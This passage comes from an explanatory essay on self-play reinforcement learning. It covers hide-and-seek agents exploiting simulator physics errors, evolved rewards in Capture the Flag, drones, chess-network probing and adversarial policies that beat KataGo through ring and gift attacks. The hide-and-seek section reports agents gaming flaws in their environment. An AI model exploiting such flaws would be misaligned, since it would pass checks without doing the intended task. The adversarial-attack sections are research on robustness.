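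Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The five tests mostly suggest that the agents are fitted to one niche.

### Was the reward or the simulator at fault?

Some of what the agents learned was of no use outside the simulator. Box surfing worked because an agent could push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, so if it stood on a box and held on to it, the box moved too. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other tricks from the project. When there was no penalty for leaving, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also exploited the way the simulator handled contact between objects to get ramps out of the arena, and seekers found they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall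 with a ramp at the right angle.

In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food around the middle of a walled arena and scored the teams only on how much the seekers ate. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while a third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a box. The researchers called this behaviour "completely surprising to us".

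| Behaviour | Would it work with real boxes and ramps? | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Running away with a box | yes | no fence and, at first, no penalty |
| Walling in the seekers | yes | a rule that seekers cannot move or resist during preparation |
| Box surfing | no | agents can push without touching the ground |
| Getting ramps out of the arena | no | errors in the physics of contact |
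| Launching off a ramp | no | errors in the physics of contact |

The reward worked properly in every case. A surfing seeker does see the hiders, and seekers trapped in a corner cannot eat the food. To prevent surfing by changing the reward, the designers would have had to foresee it and add a penalty. It would have been simpler to let agents push only when they were on the ground.

Running away with a box is harder to classify. The designers dealt with it by adding a 10-point penalty, but a fence would also have worked, so the gap can count as a fault of the reward or of the arena, depending on which one somebody decides to change. A firmer test is whether the behaviour would work in the world the simulator is supposed to represent. By that test, surfing is an error, and walling in the seekers is a legitimate and rather clever use of badly chosen rules. Learners can't make this distinction,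 because errors in the physics affect their reward in the same way as correct physics does.

The distinction also affects how impressive the progression is. Baker and colleagues count surfing as the fifth of their six strategies, but their discussion lists it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. If they had corrected the movement rule beforehand, the sequence would probably have ended at ramp defence, where they had expected it to end. One mistake in the simulator accounts for the last two phases and more than three quarters of the games played.

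### Rewards that evolve

Hide-and-seek agents get a reward at every step after preparation, while in Capture the Flag the result comes only after five minutes and thousands of actions. Each of two teams tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and a player who tags an opponent sends that opponent back to base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on this game using only the screen image and the game's points. They described the work in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), which *Science* published in 2019.

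Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Agents with a reward that people had tuned by hand improved, then levelled off below strong human players. Letting the reward evolve solved the problem. Each of 30 agents had its own weights for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, and learned to maximise the weighted total. From time to time, the system replaced agents that won too little with altered copies of better ones. The copies inherited slightly altered weights, so weights that helped agents win tended to survive.

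Early in training the agents put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later this weight shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. The agents learned early to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, a tactic familiar to human players. Halfway through training they often followed a teammate around, then mostly dropped the habit, and towards the end they defended their own base more.

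Only agents whose networks worked at two speeds learned to wait in the enemy base, so the network's design, as well as the demands of winning, influenced which tactics appeared. The full system also had other advantages, including a varied population of opponents and teammates, so the comparison with hand-tuned rewards does not isolate the effect of the evolved rewards.

The finished agents beat strong human players on maps that neither had seen. Two professional games testers, after twelve hours of practice against one fixed pair of agents, won 25% of games. Part of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better accuracy. They reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their tags, against 48%. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people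 did.

### Drones that block and slow down

Researchers have since extended competitive training from simulators to physical machines, including small racing drones. They usually train a racing drone by rewarding it at each moment for getting closer to the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared this with a reward for being ahead: 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. They tried each reward with drones training alone and in pairs.

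On open tracks, drones trained alone with the progress reward finished nearly every run. They lapped the simpler track in 4.76 seconds, compared with 5.29 seconds for drones trained alone with the other reward. But when the researchers placed obstacles in front of the gates, the drones trained alone on progress never completed a lap. To get around an obstacle, they first had to move away from the gate, and they lost points whenever they did.

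Changing the reward alone was not enough. A lone drone trained with the gate-and-lap reward completed 98% of its runs on the simpler track with obstacles, but none on the harder one. Drones trained with the same reward but against an opponent won an average of 91% of their simulated races, across tracks with and without obstacles. The two setups differed only in the presence of a second drone, so the comparison is unusually clear evidence of what competition adds.

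The paired drones learned to block, although no reward mentioned blocking. In one real race, the leader swung wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The drones also flew more cautiously if the competitor had crashed, because they would then get the points as long as they stayed in the air, whereas a drone rewarded for speed would have no reason to slow down. They averaged 5.9 metres per second with a competitor in the race and 5.3 without one, and passed the final gate at 8.3 and 5.4 respectively.

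Pasumarti and colleagues describe their reward as one for winning a race, but it also gave a drone points for every gate it passed while behind and deducted points for crashing and for turning sharply. They specified a good deal about how to fly, though nothing about how to treat an opponent.

That part proved fragile. In three real races against a drone trained on progress and overtaking, a weak flyer that lost to everyone else, the new drone crashed every time, twice when it had a clear lead. The opponent's erratic flying put it in situations it had not met in training. (In other simulated contests, researchers have trained opponents that win through odd movements alone.)

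### Where to put the ball

Table tennis allows an even narrower test because researchers can separate choosing a shot from playing it. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated humanoid robot to return a ball to any chosen spot. They then froze that skill and used self-play to train a second network that only chose among nine landing areas. This network got +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing it, 0.02 for each legal return and, early on, a small bonus for hitting the chosen area. No reward concerned the opponent's position.

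The network learned to aim away from the opponent and away from where it had sent the previous ball. The first tactic is obvious, so Dong and colleagues tested the network against a fixed rule that always aims at the area furthest from the opponent. With identical strokes on both sides, the learned choices won 73% of points against that rule, 82% against random placement and 89% against always aiming for the middle. Self-play had found a better strategy than the obvious one, though the experiment doesn't show which part of it made the difference. All these figures come from one trained strategy, and another training run might have learned different placements.

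A real robot with the same system then won three games against one recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. The simulation had left out spin, which better players rely on heavily.

Other robots have played against copies of themselves without learning from it. In *HITTER* (2025), two humanoids kept up a table tennis game while running the same policy, though they had not been trained together. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) uses the word "self-play" for a test in which two simulated robots exchanged up to 25 consecutive returns and leaves competitive training to future work.

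Sony's Ace, the strongest table tennis robot so far, owes its progress to methods that do not require self-play. Between February and April 2026, it won matches against seven professionals, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26 in women's singles. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) credits the improvement to a larger network, practice on shots recorded in matches against people, better physics models and motors, and a hand-designed reward for moving early to where the ball will arrive. Ace has still surprised experts, including the former Olympian Kinjiro Nakamura. According to Nature Asia, he watched it play a shot he had never thought possible and concluded that people might be able to play it too.

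## What self-taught players represent and what people have learned from them

Kinjiro Nakamura got his idea about the table tennis shot by watching Ace play it. People study most self-taught programs this way, from the outside, and describe what they see in human terms. To investigate whether anything inside the program corresponds to those terms, researchers can examine the numbers a network computes as it chooses a move. AlphaZero's chess network suits this work because it never saw a human game, so any human idea found inside it did not come from copying people.

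### Reading a concept off a network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes, simple formulas that try to recover a concept from a network's internal numbers. They counted as a concept anything that a program can calculate from a chess position. One of the simplest is the bishop pair, which is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. Others came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote 116 more. For one concept, the procedure is:

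1. Calculate the concept for up to 100,000 positions from human games.
2. Feed each position to the network and record the activations z, the 16,384 numbers that one of its 20 layers passes on to the next.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that bring w·z + b as close as possible to the concept, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. (For yes-or-no concepts, the formula gives a probability.) The network itself does not change.
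4. Test the formula on 30,000 new positions.

The usual score is r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the concept. If the error is 1 and the variance is 4, r² is 0.75. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

A high score may still mean little, because some concepts are easy to read even without training. The number of pieces a player has, for example, is just a sum over the input. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw description of the board and on the network before training, when its settings were random. Only if the trained network scores higher than both does the result show that training made the concept easier to read. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

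### What became readable, and when

For many concepts, the scores stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Probes could then detect whether the player to move was in check, could capture the enemy queen, or faced checkmate on the next move. In an earlier, longer version of the paper with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that probes came to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75.

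The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result from a weighted sum of concepts, to see which concepts were associated with a favourable forecast at each stage of training.

| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space first carry measurable weight in the forecasts |
| 10,000–30,000 | Most of the learning about material takes place |
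| 25,000–60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| from about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility carry much more weight |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to the conventional ones |

AlphaZero learned from wins and losses much the same value for a queen that Shannon had to write into his formula. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, described a similar sequence before seeing these results. He compared games between successive versions and judged that the one at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, while the later ones differed mainly in how well they understood attacks on the king.

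Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never became readable. Stockfish's assessment of threats was easiest to read in the early layers and harder to read in the later ones, so the network may use it as an intermediate step or store it in a form that a linear formula cannot recover.

In the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, Black's queen was open to capture. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, not in this score. AlphaZero's network has to give a forecast even when its search stops in the middle of an exchange, and it apparently partly accounts for what comes next.

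### Several ways to play the same opening

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's openings with five centuries of human games. They measured the variety of first moves in bits, where an even choice among n moves gives log₂ n. The untrained network spread its choice evenly over all 20 legal moves, which is 4.32 bits. After training, it averaged 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Human first moves instead became more varied over time, rising from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

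This contrast is less striking than it looks. Randomness in AlphaZero's training keeps some probability on every move, and its record starts with its games as a beginner, whereas the human record before 1800 consists of 135 games, mostly by fairly expert players.

A comparison between training runs says more about what winning determines. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, Black has two main replies on the third move, and many players today consider them equally good. Four runs of AlphaZero that differed only in their random starting points gave these probabilities:

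| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each of the four networks strongly prefers one reply to the Ruy Lopez, and they split two against two. Yet when McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second run, the concepts developed much as they had in the first. The reward for winning seems to have determined roughly what value the networks give a queen, while chance events early in training determined which reply they prefer. Someone who had studied only the second run might have concluded that AlphaZero had discovered that the Berlin Defence is superior.

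### Looking ahead without a search

A probe can show that a network contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. The probe may also have detected something that is only correlated with the concept. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the network's move changes.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search and examined only the network that proposes moves. They wanted to know whether, when the network chooses a move, it already represents the move it will make after the opponent's reply. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time.

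They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for instance by adding a pawn, in which Leela prefers a different move. They ran the network on both positions and copied its internal numbers for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original. If this lowered the probability of the correct move, those numbers mattered to the network's choice.

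The square where the player's *next* move would land mattered a great deal. Replacing its numbers in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding those directly involved in the current move or the alteration, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% to about 37%.

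Jenner and colleagues then traced how this information travels through Leela's attention heads, the network components that pass information between squares. One head often carried information from the landing square of the future move back to the landing square of the present one. Setting that one link, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the future landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe predicted the landing square of the future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

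The results are strong for hard puzzles that Leela gets right, but Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. This version of Leela also did not learn from its own games. It learned to reproduce the conclusions of a human-written search algorithm run with an earlier Leela model. A network trained to match a search, as AlphaZero's also is, benefits from anticipating what the search will find, so it can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to.

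Later work has extended and limited the finding. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, whose solution Leela seems to find partway through its layers and then drop. It concludes that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so a network can contain a working mechanism and still choose its move on other grounds.

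### Teaching grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have. They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play it prefers and others it rejects. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

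v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The resulting v describes something that the preferred line has more of, without giving it a name.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if it was teachable, meaning that it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct those concepts better than patterns from human games did. A concept that passes this second test may still appear in human games, because the test only compares the two sets of patterns.

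In one example, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked a pawn move near Black's king, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Later in this line, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, but only because that pawn has moved. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but using it to prepare this queen sacrifice is new.

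Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on 13 such concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

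Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But by the usual formula, a net gain of 11 puzzles with that spread across concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the estimate is less precise than reported.

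The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a grandmaster who had seen a dozen strange solutions might simply have begun to look for strange moves. Since a correct answer meant AlphaZero's move, that alone could have raised the scores. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games between the two tests would have helped to separate learning a concept from learning to favour the kind of move AlphaZero plays. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It provides good evidence that people can pick up something from a self-taught network's unusual plans, but weaker evidence that they learned these 13 concepts in particular.

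It is less clear whether AlphaZero itself uses the concepts. In a longer preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) shifted the network's activations in the direction of the weights for familiar strategic themes, and it solved more puzzles on those themes. This is evidence that such directions can influence its moves, but the test used themes that people had already labelled.

### Go players after AlphaGo

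Go provides a far larger sample, because professionals have recorded their games for centuries and have had strong programs to study with since 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They measured the quality of each move by comparing it with the one a superhuman program would have played. If the program estimates the player's chance of winning at 48% after the human move and 50% after its own, the human move is two percentage points worse. They counted a move as novel if it led to a sequence not seen in earlier games.

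After superhuman programs appeared, the quality of professionals' moves rose. Novel moves became more common and more strongly associated with good play. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how programs have changed elite play, cites related work in which quality was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Quality then improved by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment in South Korea. Go players in the army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

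It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match a program's choice, and suggests that people are copying the program's solutions and keeping them in use. Shin and colleagues argue that players also became more willing to explore. But a move that is new to professional games may be one the player saw on a computer, and copying a program automatically raises a score that measures agreement with a program.

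The very first moves have changed less. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves, and found that AI had disrupted them only modestly and briefly. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings, because players can begin in the usual corners and still depart from tradition a few moves later. Beheim also found that openings have recently become less diverse. AI may have contributed by leading players to the same moves, but the decline also coincided with a change in who plays whom, as a few large groups of players replaced many small ones.

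## Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Professional Go players copy the moves of programs that beat everyone who tries to play well, but that record gives little idea of how the programs would do against someone who plays badly in just the right way. Samuel's checkers program had weaknesses of this kind. People had to find them by playing against it, whereas researchers can now train another program to look for them.

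### Freezing the target

The researchers take a finished program, called the victim, and freeze it so that it keeps playing but stops learning. Then they train a second program, the adversary, which plays only against the victim and is rewarded for winning.

Freezing the victim turns a game for two into a problem for one. Suppose T(s, a, b) is the position that follows from position s when the adversary does a and the victim does b. The victim picks b from a policy π(b | s) that no longer changes, so the adversary faces

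T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(b | s).

Because the victim doesn't learn while the adversary trains, its replies are effectively part of the game's rules, like dice rolls. The adversary therefore can't get stuck cycling through strategies with its opponent, as self-play agents do in rock-paper-scissors. Its results also give a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. AlphaStar's exploiters played a similar role during training, but their opponents kept learning.

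### Fighters that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against the simulated wrestlers, runners and penalty takers of Bansal and colleagues. These victims had already trained for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, was rewarded only at the end of each match, and had no access to the victim's network weights.

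In one game a runner tries to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker, trained alongside the runner, won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Adversaries in the penalty game also stayed on the ground. In the wrestling game, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse against two other victims than ordinary opponents did.

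Gleave and colleagues tested whether any odd opponent would confuse the runner, using one opponent that moved at random and one that stayed still. Each won less than 1% of bouts in the blocking and wrestling games, though they won 30 to 50% in some penalty contests. The researchers then kept the runner from seeing the blocker's movements by fixing its information about the blocker's body at a typical starting position.

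| | Blocker's wins when the runner can see it | Blocker's wins when the runner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could not observe its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but lost almost all of its weakness against the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner observed, since physically blocking the runner would have worked even if it were blind. The adversary's postures also produced activity in the runner's network that differed greatly from the activity in ordinary bouts.

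Training the runner further against this adversary cut the adversary's wins from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both kept more of that skill. Gleave and colleagues then froze each repaired runner and trained a new adversary against it, which won at least as often as the first had. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which is some progress because tripping is at least a way of blocking.

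These simulated bodies are clumsy, and the figures for the blocking game come from a single trained runner. A much stronger player might not have this weakness.

### The ring

David Wu's Go program KataGo is a far harder target. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against it using AlphaZero's method with two main changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo, and when it looked ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network rather than its own. An adversary that starts from random play would lose every game to a finished KataGo, so the researchers began with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

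The first adversary exploited the way a game ends. In Go, play stops after two passes in a row. People then agree on which stray stones are dead, but the rules KataGo used for computer play count every stone left on the board as alive. The adversary secured one corner, scattered stones across the rest of the board and waited for KataGo to pass. Without look-ahead search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. In a sample of 250 games, its network predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, but it lost by 86.

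Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one wins by capturing stones, so its wins are harder to dismiss as a quibble over scoring than the first adversary's.

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary begins with a small group, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points left and cannot escape. Instead it plays elsewhere, typically forecasting a more than 99% chance of winning, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

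KataGo is much stronger than any person when it simulates 4,096 lines of play per move, but at that setting it lost 97% of its games to this adversary. It lost 82% with a million lines per move and 72% with ten million, in 50 games each. Simulating ten million lines takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers estimate that training the adversary used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

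The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues had suggested that such cycles become scarce among the strongest players of real games. KataGo is among the strongest players, but the adversary that beats it is among the weakest, and a sample of players who are all trying to play well would not include the adversary.

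Kellin Pelrine, a co-author, studied the adversary's games and used its strategy without a computer's help. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes him as an amateur. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. According to *Human games*, the project's game records, he won six of nine games against another program, Leela Zero.

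The trained adversary won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero. The adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies, so its plans often fail against an opponent that plays differently. Pelrine had learned the idea behind the attack and could adapt it. His success also shows that the adversary had not just memorised a lucky sequence of moves.

### Why self-play seldom went there

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the ring against KataGo before, although it had played itself for years and professionals had studied with it since 2019. A KataGo developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on the attacks, that self-play explores ordinary fights between groups fairly well but rarely produces rings, so the network has too few examples to learn from.

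Self-play probably also keeps them rare:

> Rings seldom appear → the network gets few corrections about them → both copies rate a surrounded ring as safe → neither copy tries to capture one → rings seldom decide a game

An adversary can break out of this loop because it does not share KataGo's forecasts:

> The adversary happens to surround a ring → KataGo leaves it undefended → the adversary wins → the moves that led there become more likely

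Rarity alone does not explain the mistake, since a network has to evaluate many positions unlike any in its training. In the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's author defends the theory that the network learned a method of counting the empty points around a group that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. If each stone's count includes its neighbours' counts, a count passed around the loop could include the same points twice.

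Wu gives another example in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players judge whether an enclosed point, called an eye, protects a group by counting the diagonal points around it that the opponent holds. This rule of thumb fails for some groups that loop back on themselves. Beginners misjudge those groups too, but they usually understand once someone explains the exception.

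### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. They later added more such positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a KataGo network that looked at only 32 lines per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 lines per move, still by capturing rings.

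Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two of their own. In the first, iterated adversarial training, they trained KataGo against the adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

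All the adversaries below trained against the finished version of the program they attacked.

| Program attacked | Style of attack | Lines searched per move by the program | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
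| | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, continued from round eight | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | ring, continued from round eight | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | ring, from an early adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | ring, from an early adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

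(The share for the undefended KataGo is 10% here and 14% in the earlier study because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's own training costs higher.)

The gift attack is a new weakness. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one in return. But the adversary has set up the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules of Go forbid. A group of the adversary's stones that would otherwise have been captured then survives. The developer who commented on *Beyond the Board* found that the network's raw forecasts for these positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule because it matters in so few positions. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so deeper search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring weakness.

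After nine rounds of training, the final program, given a modest amount of search, beat all the earlier adversaries in the series nearly every time. The adversary that started from an early version also rarely won once the program searched 4,096 lines, but the one from the last round still won often when the program searched sixteen times as many. The training also weakened the program's ordinary play, and the KataGo network it had started from won 66% of its games against the final program.

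The transformer result is weaker evidence than the 78% suggests. Tseng and colleagues had to train their own network from scratch and could give it only a small fraction of KataGo's training. It reached the level of top human players only with deep search. Its failure still shows that a network can have the same flaw without working outwards from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the more likely cause, because practice against an identical opponent discourages exploration.

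Another experiment complicates that explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. In tests on 24 recorded games by the ring adversary, the attack had a 70% chance of working against the conventional network and a 24% chance against one with some transformer layers. So a network can acquire the flaw from human games too, perhaps because rings are just as rare there. The network with transformer layers looks promising, but recorded games are an easy test because the adversary can't adapt to it. The hand-trained KataGo of 2023 also beat the old adversary, then lost to a retrained one.

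### KataGo since then

The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers continued training on blind spots and misjudged positions through 2025, according to a note on its *Extra Networks* page. In an undated interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because there will always be some unusual combination of a large ring and other features that the network misjudges.

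In 2026 KataGo adopted a network design based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its announcement *Transformers are here*. That may well be true of its customers' games, but customers don't deliberately build the rings used in the attack. To learn whether the new networks resist the attack, somebody has to freeze one and train a new adversary against it.

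### Too little practice, or the wrong target?

These results may mean that KataGo's training left a gap that more varied opponents would fill. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. But such a collection is hard to produce. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

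Each adversary also finds few different flaws, because once it can win by exploiting one, its reward doesn't increase for finding another. The KataGo developer thinks that any one adversary will find one or two flaws more or less by accident and miss the many others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative called MADRID, which searches directly for many different situations in which a program plays badly, without training an adversary.

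The number of possible cases, by contrast, is enormous. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and can have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and the number of empty points around each group also varies. Nine successive adversaries all used rings that differed in ways people barely notice, yet practising against one version did not properly prepare the defender for the next.

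The other reading is that average strength and worst-case strength are separate goals, and self-play trains only for the average. Let W(o) be a program's chance of beating opponent o, and μ(o) the share of its games that it plays against o. Training raises

Σ μ(o) W(o),

while security depends on the smallest W(o), however rare that opponent is. To take invented numbers, suppose rings decide one self-play game in 100,000, and the program loses every one of those. A complete cure would raise its win rate by a thousandth of a percentage point, which no ordinary match could detect. An opponent who can produce a ring at will beats the same program every time.

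Perfect play would achieve both goals, so the rules of Go don't force a trade-off between them. A limited network and training budget still can, which may be why the program lost ordinary strength over the nine rounds. *Extra Networks* describes another possible example, a small network from September 2025 that seems to owe its strength to tuning for matches against superhuman programs. According to the page, the network may be fragile when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations.

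The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports much of each. The flaw did come from a lack of practice, and practice removed most of the known cases. But rewarding a program for beating itself gives it almost no incentive to find the remaining ones. Adversarial training rewards resistance only to the opponents that the program meets, and the results of the nine rounds closely match this. Whether that resistance extends to a new opponent depends on how the network generalises, which the reward does not determine.

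Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill, choosing the next few moves in its place, would consistently do much better. This standard does not depend on a list of attacks. None of the defended programs meets it, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the stones inside the ring.

If more practice is going to close the gap, successful new attacks should take steadily more computation. KataGo's own networks showed little sign of this between May 2023 and May 2024. The adversary that won 47% of its games against the earlier network used about 3,400 days of processor time in total, and the one that won 75% against the later network used about 3,700.

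## Self-taught agents among people in cooperative games and driving

Researchers have to train an adversary to find the positions that a self-taught program handles badly, but a well-meaning partner can create such positions accidentally by playing differently from the copies the program practised with.

### When a partner's mistake costs both players

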